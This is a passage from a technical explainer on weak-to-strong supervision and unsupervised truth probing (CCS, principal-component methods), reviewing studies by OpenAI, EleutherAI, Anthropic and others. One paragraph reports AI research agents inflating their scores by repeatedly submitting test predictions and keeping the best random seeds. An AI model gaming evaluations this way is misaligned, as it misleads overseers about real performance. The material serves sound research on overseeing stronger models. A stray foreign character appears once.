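The correlation does not prove causation, because both accuracies could rise with general ability over a training run. Neighbouring checkpoints are also very similar, so the reported p-values, as low as 10⁻²⁵, greatly overstate the evidence. The two accuracies are also nearly the same measurement, since both come from a linear classifier on the same model's activations, trained on correct labels in one case and weak labels in the other. If the activations improve, both should rise, even if the student corrects no larger share of its supervisor's errors.

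Each model family also had only one supervisor, so the study did not vary the kind of error. In the two-feature example, separability stays the same while the student's accuracy falls from 98% to 80%. A better causal test would keep the checkpoint and the supervisor's accuracy fixed and change how predictable the supervisor's errors are from the activations, as Burns and colleagues did with their random flips. A test of separability itself would weaken the relevant direction in one model's activations and measure whether the student loses its advantage.

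## Training a probe on weak labels, compared with fine-tuning the whole model

Fine-tuning on weak labels has usually given more accurate answers than training a probe on the same kinds of task. Training a probe takes much less compute, though, and some recent methods use a probe to clean up the labels before fine-tuning.

### The training procedure

An experiment needs four sets of questions that do not overlap.

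| Set | Labels | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's training set | Correct | Training the weak supervisor |
| Student's training set | Supervisor's | Training the probe or fine-tuning the strong model |
| Validation set | Supervisor's | Deciding when to stop and which settings to use |
| Test set | Correct | Scoring the supervisor and every student |

The supervisor must not label questions it trained on, because it may have memorised their answers and would then make unrealistically few mistakes. Burns and colleagues also kept questions that share a premise on the same side of the split.

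To train a probe, the researcher runs the strong model once over all the questions and saves one vector for each. With 20,000 questions and 4,096 numbers per vector, the saved vectors take up about 160 megabytes, and training a probe on them takes seconds or minutes.

The weak labels can be hard (true or false) or soft, meaning the supervisor's probability *p* that the answer is true. If the probe gives probability *q*, its loss on that question is

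loss = −*p* log *q* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*)

The slope of this loss with respect to the probe's score is *q* − *p*. For a probe that starts at *q* = 0.5, a soft label of 0.55 gives a slope of −0.05, while the same label rounded to 1 gives −0.5. Soft labels therefore reduce the influence of answers to which the supervisor assigned a probability near 0.5. This helps if the supervisor's errors are mostly among those answers, and Burns and colleagues found that their supervisors' probabilities were usually well calibrated. Soft labels don't help when the supervisor assigns a high probability to a misconception.

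Most probes are also trained with a penalty on large weights, λ‖*w*‖², added to the loss. With squared loss and uncorrelated directions in the activations, the penalty multiplies the weight along a direction with variance *v* by *v*/(*v* + λ). At λ = 0.1, a direction with variance 1 keeps 91% of its weight and one with variance 0.01 keeps 9%. A strong penalty therefore makes the probe rely more on high-variance directions. This helps when truth lies along high-variance directions and the supervisor's errors lie along low-variance ones, and hurts in the reverse case. Stopping gradient descent early has a similar effect, because the probe learns high-variance directions first.

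Without correct answers, a researcher has to choose the penalty and the stopping point by agreement with weak validation labels, which rewards copying the supervisor. When Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on their language tasks, stopping at the best point according to the correct answers gave a performance gap recovered (PGR) about 0.15 higher than training to the end. Stopping at the best point according to the weak labels gave only about a third of that gain. Even a small validation set with trusted answers is therefore useful.

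Interpreting the accuracy of a probe trained on weak labels requires comparing it with the accuracy of the weak supervisor, a probe trained on correct labels, and the strong model fine-tuned on correct labels and on weak ones. If the probe trained on correct labels scores 90% and the one trained on weak labels scores 75%, the weak labels are limiting accuracy. If both score 75%, better labels would not help. The strong model's accuracy with a good prompt is another useful baseline, since the largest models that Burns and colleagues tested did about as well on many tasks with five worked examples in the prompt as after fine-tuning.

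### OpenAI's five-way comparison

Burns and colleagues compared five ways of training on a subset of their 22 language tasks, with probes on the model's final layer.

| Fine-tuned on | Probe trained on | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Weak labels | Below 72% |
| Nothing | Correct labels | 72% |
| Weak labels | No probe | Below 78% |
| Weak labels | Correct labels | 78% |
| Correct labels | No probe | 82% |

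Label errors can't explain the 10-point gap between the ground-truth probe and the fine-tuned model, because both trained on correct labels. Burns and colleagues conclude that the final activations do not represent the best solution to most tasks in a completely linear way. But the gap may be larger than the part of the model's knowledge that probes miss, because fine-tuning on correct labels may teach the model something new, and the final layer may not be the best place to probe. In a 2026 study of preference data, described below, probe accuracy peaked in the middle-to-late layers.

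Fine-tuning on weak labels first raised the ground-truth probe's accuracy from 72% to 78%, which closes 60% of the gap. Training on partly wrong labels therefore made the correct answers more linearly separable. This is probably because a fine-tuned model produces its answer through a linear layer on its final activations, so training has to put the information that predicts the labels into a form this layer can use. Most of the labels are correct, so much of that information is about the truth. The layer also gives weight to features that predict the supervisor's mistakes, but a new probe trained on correct labels can give them no weight. Burns and colleagues compare this with earlier work by Kirichenko and others, who found that a model fine-tuned on biased labels can give very biased answers while its activations still encode the intended concept well.

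The final probe was trained on correct labels, so the 78% is not a result of weak supervision alone. A new probe trained on the same weak labels could lower its training loss by reproducing the supervisor's mistakes, just as the layer it replaced could. Burns and colleagues suggest fine-tuning on weak labels to make the concept more linear and then applying a probe method designed for weak labels, but the five-way comparison does not include that combination.

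A few correct labels may be enough for the second step. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B first on weak labels from the much smaller Qwen1.5 0.5B and then on correct ones. They assumed a weak label costs a tenth as much as a correct one. Buying only weak labels worked best with a budget worth 64 correct labels or fewer, a mixture worked best between 256 and 512, and buying only correct labels worked best from 1,024. On three of the tasks, a budget worth 257 correct labels gave 77% accuracy when about nine in ten of the labels were weak. Larger models needed fewer correct labels. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, between 256 and 1,024 correct labels were enough to elicit most of Llama 3 70B's knowledge, but did not do so reliably for the 8B model. Mallen and Belrose fine-tuned the model in both steps,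 so their results are only indirect evidence about using a probe in the second step.

### Where probes and fine-tuning behave alike

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues repeated their main experiments with probes only. They froze both models, trained a probe on the smaller one with correct labels, and used that probe's answers as labels to train a probe on the larger one. They used no weight penalty and decided when to stop training by measuring agreement with weak labels on validation data. Accuracy was lower than with fine-tuning, but the trends across model sizes were similar. The experiments also ran so much faster that they used probes to try out new ideas.

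There is a theoretical reason to expect similar trends. If fine-tuning changes the weights θ only slightly from their pretrained values θ₀, then

score(*x*; θ) ≈ score(*x*; θ₀) + ∇score(*x*; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here ∇score lists how much the score would change with each weight. The right-hand side is linear in the weight changes, so fine-tuning acts like a linear probe whose features are these sensitivities. These billions of features include the final activations, which are the sensitivities to the weights of the last layer. This lets Wu and Sahai cover fine-tuning and probing with a single theorem. It also suggests why fine-tuning can reach higher accuracy than probing but has more ways to copy a supervisor. The approximation is incomplete, because in OpenAI's comparison fine-tuning changed the activations enough to add six points to a probe's accuracy.

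Burns and colleagues ran a similar test with images. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that was right 56.6% of the time. The students were linear probes on two models that had learned from images alone. The probe on the smaller model reached 60.7%, with a ceiling of 63.7% (PGR 0.58), and the probe on the larger one reached 64.2%, with a ceiling of 74.9% (PGR 0.42). Some of the gains on language tasks may have come from answers the students read in pretraining, which could not have happened here because the pretraining data had no labels. Mulgund and Pabbaraju later beat the 64.2% with the same supervisor and frozen features by training a combination of 100 logistic classifiers, so the result also depends on how the probe is fitted.

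### Whether large models copy their supervisors

One argument for probes is that a fine-tuned model has enough capacity to learn the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that fine-tuned students copied some of these mistakes. The students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell. But larger students agreed with the supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller ones, despite their greater capacity. One explanation is that a large pretrained model has a prominent feature for the correct answer and none for a small model's particular mistakes.

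They could reduce the copying further by changing the training target to

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1

If the supervisor gives a statement a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.9, the target is 0.825 when α is 0.75, the value Burns and colleagues used for their largest students. Training then lowers the student's probability only slightly, instead of towards 0.3. This "confidence loss" raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 for the largest student with the smallest supervisor. For small students it was slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning.

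Restricting what training can change did not help in the same way. In preliminary tests, Burns and colleagues got no significant improvement from stronger weight penalties, from low-rank updates (LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights) or from training a probe first and then fine-tuning every layer. They did not tune these methods thoroughly, but the results suggest that limiting a large model's capacity adds little protection against copying on these tasks.

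Human mistakes may be easier to copy than a weak model's, because language models learn from text that people wrote. When Burns and colleagues created artificial labels that were wrong on the longest questions, students learned those errors much faster than the errors of a real weak model. Their finding about large students may therefore not apply to human supervisors.

### EleutherAI's follow-up

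*Experiments in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (EleutherAI, 2024) tested probes more directly. The strong model was Llama 3 8B, and the supervisor was a fine-tuned Qwen1.5 0.5B. Four of the 25 datasets were too easy to be informative. On the other 21, the strong model with ordinary fine-tuning on the weak labels always beat the supervisor.

They trained two kinds of probe on the activations at layer 16 of 32, with the supervisor's answers as labels. One was logistic regression with a weight penalty of 0.01. The other was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which is not linear and averages the weak labels of the 50 training questions with the most similar activations. They used these probes in three ways:

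- **Predicting:** the probe itself answers the test questions.
- **Filtering:** the researchers drop the 10% of training questions on which the probe disagrees most with the supervisor, then fine-tune on the rest.
- **Relabelling:** the researchers replace all the supervisor's labels with the probe's answers, then fine-tune on those.

All three did worse overall than ordinary fine-tuning. They beat it on some datasets but did poorly on many others, and some PGRs were so low that EleutherAI left them off the graph. Other penalties and layers gave no clear improvement. Retraining a fresh copy of the strong model on the first copy's answers did not consistently help either.

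The benefit of filtering is limited. If 20% of the labels are wrong and filtering drops 10% of all labels, half of them wrong, the error rate among the rest falls only to 16.7%. If the dropped labels are wrong exactly as often as average, the error rate stays at 20% and the student has less training data.

Replacing the supervisor's labels with a linear probe's can lower the number of errors but leave errors that are easier for the student to learn, because a linear probe's answers, including the wrong ones, are by definition easy to predict from the activations. The probe also relabelled the questions it had trained on, where it had already partly fitted the supervisor's mistakes.

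### Layer, model size or method

EleutherAI's results look more negative than OpenAI's partly because the two groups used different baselines. In OpenAI's appendix, the supervisor and the ceiling were both probes, whereas EleutherAI compared its probes with a fine-tuned supervisor and ceiling. Going by OpenAI's averages, if a fine-tuned supervisor scored 75%, a probe trained on correct labels would score 72% and a fine-tuned ceiling 82%. The probe's PGR would then be (72 − 75)/(82 − 75), or −0.43, and better labels could not raise it because the labels are already correct. OpenAI also found fine-tuning more accurate than probing, so the two sets of results do not contradict each other.

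The choice of layer probably explains little, since EleutherAI tried earlier and later layers and found the middle ones only slightly better. Model size is harder to rule out as an explanation. EleutherAI warns that its negative results may not hold for larger models, and the confidence loss helped OpenAI's largest student models a lot but had at most a small effect on Llama 3 8B.

The method of relabelling also matters. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reports gains with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model supervised by one with 1.8 billion. Its method trains a classifier to predict which questions the strong model can answer, and labels those with the strong model's own answers. For the rest, it keeps the weak labels but smooths them across similar questions. EleutherAI replaced every label with the answer of a probe trained only on the supervisor's labels. The 14-billion-parameter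 student is not much larger than EleutherAI's, so method is a likelier explanation for the different results than size, although the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

Training a probe on ground-truth labels for each of EleutherAI's datasets would have largely shown whether the weak labels were at fault or the correct answers were not linearly separable at that layer. Low accuracy would have meant the second.

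### Probe labels when correct labels are scarce

A probe's answers are more useful as training labels when most of the questions have no labels. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, started with 500 pairs of chatbot responses, each labeled with the response people preferred. They trained a linear probe on activations from three layers just past the middle of the model, used it to label up to 50,000 more pairs, and fine-tuned the model on those labels.

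One experiment compared the probe on a small Qwen model with a classifier made by fine-tuning that model with LoRA on the same 500 pairs.

| Dataset | Linear probe | Fine-tuned classifier |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 57.7% | 56.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Nectar | 75.3% | 85.5% |

The probe did better than fine-tuning on two datasets, though by very little on HH-RLHF, where human annotators agree only about 63% of the time. It did 10 points worse on Nectar, so fine-tuning can do better on some tasks even with 500 labels. When asked which response was better, the smallest models performed at chance, but a 14-billion-parameter model reached 89.9% on Nectar.

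For each of five language models, Galatolo and Beloucif then compared a version fine-tuned on the probe's 50,000 labels with one fine-tuned on the 500 correct labels. Another language model judged their responses to 500 prompts from HH-RLHF. The version trained on the probe's labels did better for four of the five models, but its advantage was clearly larger than chance for only two. It won 47% of comparisons against 29% for the largest model, and 41% against 30% for Llama 3.2 3B. When the researchers increased the number of correct labels, the version trained on them overtook the other at between 1,000 and 2,500 labels for four models, and before 1,000 for the fifth.

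Unlike EleutherAI's relabelling, this study trained the probe on correct labels and used it to label 50,000 pairs that had no labels. EleutherAI's students already had a weak label for every question. The study therefore shows that a probe can extend a small number of good labels to unlabelled data, but not that it can correct bad labels. It also concerns preferences, which need not follow the truth.

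The resulting labels were still very noisy, so the fine-tuning method had to tolerate errors. When fine-tuned with DPO, a widely used method, the smallest model won 17% of its comparisons with a model trained on all 50,000 original labels and lost 63%. Softening the labels, so that training treated each one as possibly wrong, raised its wins to 25% and reduced its losses to 40%.

### Probes in automated weak-to-strong research

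The Claude agents that reached a PGR of 0.97 in Anthropic's 2026 experiment also used probes to choose training data. The task was to predict which of two chatbot responses people preferred, with Qwen1.5 0.5B supervising Qwen3 4B. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail, but not the one that reached 0.97.

| Method | What it uses from the strong model to choose or adjust labels | PGR |
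|---|---|---|
| CCS with evolution strategy | Activations | 0.93 |
| EM posterior | Output probabilities | 0.78 |
| Overlap density | Activations | 0.75 |
| MDL curriculum | Nothing | 0.68 |
| Epiplexity | Predictions and training losses | 0.62 |

The human researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods to reach 0.23. All five of the agents' methods use the fine-tuned strong model as the final classifier, and those that include a probe use it only to decide which weak labels to trust.

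The method with the highest score starts with contrast-consistent search (CCS), which fits a probe without any labels. The method uses the weak labels only to choose which end of the probe's direction counts as "preferred". Each example's weight in training is the higher of the probe's and the supervisor's confidences if they agree, and close to zero if they disagree. After a round of fine-tuning on the reweighted examples, the method makes small random changes to the model's parameters and moves towards those that make its answers more confident and more consistent when the two responses swap places. Finally, it combines 16 models trained this way. Wen and colleagues do not report how much of the 0.93 comes from the probe rather than the other steps.

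Overlap density is closer to EleutherAI's filtering. It trains a logistic probe on part of the weakly labelled data and tests whether the probe can predict the supervisor's labels on the rest, so that no example influences its own score. It combines this test with three other measures, such as whether examples with similar activations have the same label, and keeps the best-scoring half of the data. This favours labels that are easy to predict from the activations. It should remove random labelling errors but would tend to keep errors that reflect a misconception encoded in the activations.

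These scores are somewhat inflated. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the test set also served as a validation set, and some agents trained with many random seeds and kept the one that scored best. Anthropic reports that the best method still transferred to new kinds of data, with PGRs of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse.

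The failed test on Claude Sonnet 4 is only weak evidence about probes, because the method tested did not use the model's activations. Anthropic calls that method the agents' most effective, and Wen and colleagues identify it as EM posterior, which uses the strong model's output probabilities. It improved the score by half a point, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that the model's one-word choices between responses gave too weak a signal to correct the labels. A method that reads activations might get a stronger signal, but they did not try such a method at that scale.

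### Choosing between a probe and fine-tuning

The first step is to check whether a probe trained on correct labels is more accurate than the supervisor, which takes a few hundred trusted answers. If this probe scores 72% and the supervisor scores 75%, a probe trained on the supervisor's labels has almost no chance of improving on them. If it scores 90%, training on the supervisor's labels is worth trying. Yao and colleagues' checkpoint study suggests that gains over a supervisor tend to be larger in models where probes trained on correct labels do well.

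A probe is a reasonable choice when there are only a few hundred labels, or when the researcher wants to compare many layers, datasets or sets of labels quickly. It also leaves the model unchanged, so the supervisor's mistakes can't alter the activations that the researcher may want to examine later.

Fine-tuning is the better default when there are thousands of weak labels and accuracy matters most. The confidence loss is worth adding if the strong model is far larger than its supervisor. If a few hundred correct labels are also available, they are best used in a second round of training, after the weak labels. A probe can help decide which weak labels to keep, but the evidence is mixed. The probe should not score examples it was trained on.

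Some researchers avoid weak labels by training on easy questions that people can answer correctly. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) compared probes, fine-tuning and prompting in this setting, and found in its prompting experiments with Llama 2 70B that easy examples were surprisingly good supervision for hard questions. But when Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on easy chess puzzles, the models did no better on hard puzzles than before. Correct labels also don't guarantee that a probe finds the truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues trained a probe on correctly labelled number comparisons and used it to judge solutions to maths problems. The probe became less accurate when the prompts contained a feature more prominent than correctness, such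 as a character who agreed with one of the solutions.

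## Finding a truth direction without labels

A probe that never sees the supervisor's answers can't learn mistakes from them, but finding one requires some property of truth other than agreement with labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which uses logical consistency: a statement and its negation can't both be true, and one of them must be.

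Human error can still affect a method that uses no labels, because the method could find what people commonly believe instead of what is true.

### How contrast-consistent search works

CCS starts with yes-or-no questions whose answers are unknown, and fits a probe in four steps:

1. Write each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". The two texts form a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
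2. Run the model on both texts and save the activations at the last token, *h*⁺ for "Yes" and *h*⁻ for "No".
3. Centre each half separately, by subtracting the average of all the "Yes" activations from each *h*⁺ and the average of all the "No" activations from each *h*⁻.
4. Fit a linear probe that gives each text a probability of being true, *p*⁺ for "Yes" and *p*⁻ for "No", so as to minimise the average loss over all pairs.

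The third step is necessary because the most obvious difference between the two texts is the last word. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 5 after "Yes" and −5 after "No", and the second is 1 for true texts and −1 for false ones. Without centring, a probe could use only the first number, give every "Yes" text a probability near 1 and every "No" text a probability near 0, and so answer yes to everything. If half of the correct answers are yes, the "Yes" texts average (5, 0) and the "No" texts average (−5, 0). Subtracting each group's average from its own texts sets the first number to zero and leaves the second unchanged.

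The loss for one pair is

loss = (*p*⁺ + *p*⁻ − 1)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second measures confidence and is zero when the probe gives at least one of the texts a probability of 0. Here are the values for a question whose correct answer is yes.

| Probe | *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
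|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Good, but reversed | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A probe could minimize the consistency term alone by always giving 0.5, and the confidence term alone by always giving 0. After training, the probability of "yes" is the average of *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻, which is 0.85 for the good probe.

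Centring also assumes that the correct answer is sometimes yes and sometimes no. If every correct answer in the two-number example were yes, the halves would average (5, 1) and (−5, −1), and subtracting those averages would remove truth as well. Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct solutions in a set of maths problems. CCS did significantly worse when every training solution was correct, but when every solution was incorrect it did as well as with a balanced set or better. They found the的 second result surprising, since centring should remove truth in that case too.

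### The principal-component method

Burns and colleagues also tested a simpler method that uses the same centred pairs. For each question, it subtracts the "No" activation from the "Yes" activation. It then finds the direction along which these differences vary most, their top principal component, and answers each question by whether its difference falls above or below zero along that direction.

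This has more in common with CCS than it may seem. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, write X and Y for the positions of a pair's two centred activations along some direction. The variance of their difference is

Var(X − Y) = E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY)

where E is the average over all pairs. The first two terms are large when the activations lie far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last is large when X and Y have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. A direction with high variance therefore tends to have a low CCS loss too.

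The size of a feature matters more here than it does with labels. In the earlier example of a truth feature and a belief feature, the supervisor was right 80% of the time and *s* set the size of the belief feature. If the differences within contrast pairs follow the same pattern, the two ways of finding a direction have these accuracies on disagreement cases:

| *s* | Probe trained on weak labels | Top principal component |
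|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75.9% | 97.1% |
| 2 | 5.1% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 4.2% |

The label-free method does better in every row, because the supervisor's answers don't pull it towards the belief feature. Its advantage is large when the truth feature is more prominent than the belief feature. At *s* = 3 the belief feature is larger, and both methods mostly return the supervisor's answer.

### Which end means "true"

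Neither method determines which end of its direction means "true". The loss is symmetric in *p*⁺ and *p*⁻, so a good probe and its reverse score the same. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary. Burns and colleagues scored both orientations against the correct answers and kept the better one.

A user without correct answers can choose which end of the direction means "true" by checking which one agrees with most of a few weak labels. If the probe and the supervisor are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of questions, and a user with 25 weak labels will pick the correct end about 97% of the time. The supervisor's mistakes can then affect the probe only by reversing it. A reversal is more likely if the 25 questions all come from a subject on which the supervisor holds a misconception.

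A logical test can replace even these labels. If the probe puts two statements in opposite groups, one of them should be false, so joining them with "and" should produce a false statement. Whichever group the probe puts the joined statement in is then the false group. Burns and colleagues proposed this in principle, and *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* (Bashkansky et al., 2023) used the same kind of logic to make CCS fully unsupervised. This method depends on the probe working on joined statements, where the probes of Bürger and colleagues lost much of their accuracy.

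### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets that covered sentiment, topics, entailment, story endings, reading comprehension and common sense. They used about nine prompts and up to 1,000 examples per dataset, with 60% of the examples for training and 40% for testing. They ran CCS ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss, a choice that requires no labels. They used six models but left T0 out of the averages because its training had included nine of the ten datasets. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

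| Method | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | 64.3 | 76.3 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 67.2 |
| Top principal component | 65.7 | 77.0 | 60.8 | 68.3 | 78.8 | 70.1 |
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 71.2 |
| Probe trained on correct labels | 79.8 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 83.7 |

CCS was 4 points more accurate on average than asking the model directly. This was a fairly demanding comparison, because Burns and colleagues had adjusted the cut-off on the model's own scores so that it gave each answer half the time, which raised the accuracy of asking directly by about 5 points. But most of the gain from CCS came from T5, and without it the average gain would be under 2 points. CCS also closed only about a quarter of the gap between asking directly and a linear probe trained on the correct labels.

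Two other results suggest that CCS found something more general than features specific to each dataset. A probe fitted to Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on the other datasets, slightly more than probes fitted to each dataset separately. CCS accuracy also varied less with prompt wording, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points compared with 6.1 for asking the model directly.

Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting absurdly wrong answers at the start of the prompt. Only UnifiedQA was much affected. Its accuracy when asked directly fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. Correct answers at the start of the prompt had a similar effect, so the prefix may have just confused the model. The result therefore doesn't clearly show that the model still knew the right answers when it gave wrong ones.

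### Random probes and other checks

CCS scores far above 50%, a natural baseline for a method without labels, but Roger (2023) showed in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* that this baseline is too low. The random directions from which CCS starts averaged 75% on some easy datasets without any training.

A random direction can score above 50% partly because the scoring allows a probe's answers to be reversed if fewer than half are correct. On 400 test questions, though, this would raise the average accuracy of a classifier unrelated to truth only from 50% to about 52%. The rest of the improvement over chance must come from the activations. If the activations for true and false texts differ strongly enough, even a random direction will usually pick up some of the difference.

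Roger used UnifiedQA and GPT-J, and only datasets on which a probe trained on correct labels reached at least 90% accuracy. CCS still did clearly better than random directions. A member of the CCS team replied that raising accuracy from 75% to 95% cuts errors to a fifth, and doubted that random directions do so well on most models and datasets. The reply seems right, but the random baseline still makes high accuracy weaker evidence that the consistency loss picked out a rare direction. The baseline doesn't affect the 4-point gain over asking the model directly.

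Roger also tested whether the direction is unique. He ran CCS, then ran it again with the new direction required to be at right angles to the first, and repeated this 20 times. Accuracy fell only slightly, for example from 92% on the first run to 91% on the second with one probe for all the datasets on UnifiedQA. But when he removed the difference between the average true and average false activations, both CCS and supervised probes did no better than guessing.

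These results are compatible. Suppose true texts average (1, 1) and false ones (−1, −1), with little variation around those averages. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, and each separates the two classes. Removing (1, 0) leaves (0, 1), which still separates them, but removing (1, 1) makes the averages equal. CCS therefore finds one of many directions that partly overlap with the difference of means. The CCS team member noted that if these directions sort texts into nearly the same two groups, the choice between them may not matter. It would matter if they disagreed on questions that no human can check.

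CCS probes were less consistent on new questions than the theory suggests. Their test loss was sometimes above 0.20, the loss of a probe that always gives 0.4. They often rated both halves of a pair true or both false, and got the answer right because they usually gave the correct half a higher probability of being true. On GPT-J's last layer, adding a remark such as "That's right!" after the answer made CCS much less accurate, while supervised probes kept their accuracy. Using activations from eight layers earlier reduced this problem.

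### Arbitrary features can satisfy the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss does not single out knowledge. The construction is short:

1. Choose any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of letters. Let *q* be 1 for questions that have the property and 0 for the rest.
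2. Define a probe with *p*⁺ = *q* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *q*.
3. The two probabilities always add up to 1, so the consistency term is zero.
4. One of them is always 0, so the confidence term is zero too.

The total loss is zero, the lowest possible value, and the probe's answer to each question is *q*. A probe that perfectly tracks the number of letters therefore has the same loss as one that perfectly tracks the truth.

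Real probes never give exactly 0 or 1, so a second theorem covers probes with any loss. It uses a symmetric confidence term, min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻, 1 − *p*⁺, 1 − *p*⁻)², because the original term rewards probabilities near 0 but not near 1. With this term, any probe can be changed to match any property without changing its loss. Wherever the probe's answer differs from the property, *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ are replaced with 1 − *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻. For the good probe above, (0.9, 0.2) becomes (0.1, 0.8). Both loss terms stay at 0.01, but the probability of "yes" falls from 0.85 to 0.15.

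So it is wrong, at least as far as the loss is concerned, to argue that few features other than truth satisfy the consistency conditions. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems don't show that training will find an arbitrary feature, or even that a linear probe can express one. A linear probe can track a property on new questions only if some direction in the activations puts the "Yes" and "No" halves of each pair on opposite sides, and the halves swap sides when the property changes. Probably few models have such a direction for the number of letters. The restriction is weaker on training questions, where a linear probe can fit almost any property because there are only 600 pairs and each activation has 4,096 numbers. This may explain the high test losses that Roger found.

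Whether CCS finds truth therefore depends on which suitable features the activations contain and how prominent they are. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues appended "Banana" to a random half of a set of film-review prompts and "Shed" to the other half. They read activations from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, and fitted probes from 50 random starts. All the label-free methods fell to about 50% accuracy on the reviews. The principal-component method sorted the prompts by the added word instead, and so did CCS from many starting points. A probe trained on correct labels still worked, so the activations encoded the right answer linearly.

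The effect was not universal. On a dataset about topics, the principal-component method still found the right answer in Chinchilla, and a model fine-tuned to follow instructions was less affected. In other experiments, the methods found a character's opinion.

CCS and the principal-component method also agreed more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. Since the second method has no explicit consistency term, Farquhar and colleagues concluded that CCS's results come mostly from the contrast pairs.

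### Cluster normalisation

The word "Banana" can mislead these methods even though it appears in both halves of a pair, so subtracting one half from the other should cancel it. Laurito and colleagues explain that a model may also represent combinations of features, such as "positive" together with "Banana", and these combinations don't cancel.

Suppose the difference between the halves consists of two numbers. The first is 6 when the prompt ends in "Banana" and 2 when it ends in "Shed", and the second is 1 or −1 depending on the correct answer. Ordinary centring subtracts the overall average, which is 4 for the first number and 0 for the second. The first number then becomes 2 or −2 depending on the word, so its variance is 4, compared with 1 for the second number. The top principal component therefore separates the prompts by their last word rather than by the correct answer.

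Cluster normalisation removes the word by centring similar pairs together:

1. Average the two activations in each pair. Anything that differs between the halves, including which one is true, should mostly cancel, while shared features such as "Banana" remain.
2. Group the pairs by these averages with a clustering algorithm.
3. Centre and rescale the "Yes" and "No" activations separately within each group, then fit the probe as usual.

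In the example, the first number now averages 6 for the "Banana" pairs and 2 for the "Shed" pairs. Subtracting each group's average sets the first number to zero and leaves truth.

Laurito and colleagues repeated the random-word experiment with Mistral-7B. Cluster normalisation raised the accuracy of CCS from 53% to 77% and that of the principal-component method from 51% to 81%. A probe trained on correct labels reached 94%. When the prompt contained a character's opinion instead, cluster normalisation raised the accuracy of CCS from 56% to 77%, but that of the principal-component method only from 68% to 69%.

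Cluster normalisation did not reduce sensitivity to the prompt. On a set of true and false claims that included common misconceptions, the principal-component method scored 66% with a plain prompt and 79% with one instructing the model to interpret each claim literally and avoid myths, whether or not cluster normalisation was used. A probe trained on correct labels scored 81% with both prompts, so truth was less prominent with the plain prompt, but a probe trained on labels could still recover it equally well.

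The method also assumes that the average of a pair contains no information about truth, an assumption that Laurito and colleagues say needs more study. Small groups are also a risk, because if nearly all the correct answers in a group are yes, centring that group will remove much of the truth feature, just as it does for a whole dataset with one answer. Canavan and colleagues tried cluster normalisation in some of their tests and found that it didn't change their negative conclusions.

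The failures first reported may also have been somewhat more severe than is typical. Laurito and colleagues generally found weaker distraction than Farquhar and colleagues had, and on three models they could not reproduce an experiment in which a character's opinion was only implied.

### Why results vary between runs

On some datasets, the accuracy of CCS depends heavily on the random direction it starts from. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, ran it from 30 starting points on each of nine datasets, using a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model. On statements about cities, every run reached about 99% accuracy. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy ranged from 49% to 90%.

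They then removed one term of the loss at a time on five datasets where CCS worked well. Average accuracy was between 60% and 70% with only the consistency term, and between 81% and 100% with only the confidence term. A probe can easily satisfy the consistency term along a direction in which the activations hardly vary, because all the probabilities there are near 0.5. The confidence term pushes the probe towards directions with high variance, which often include truth on these datasets.

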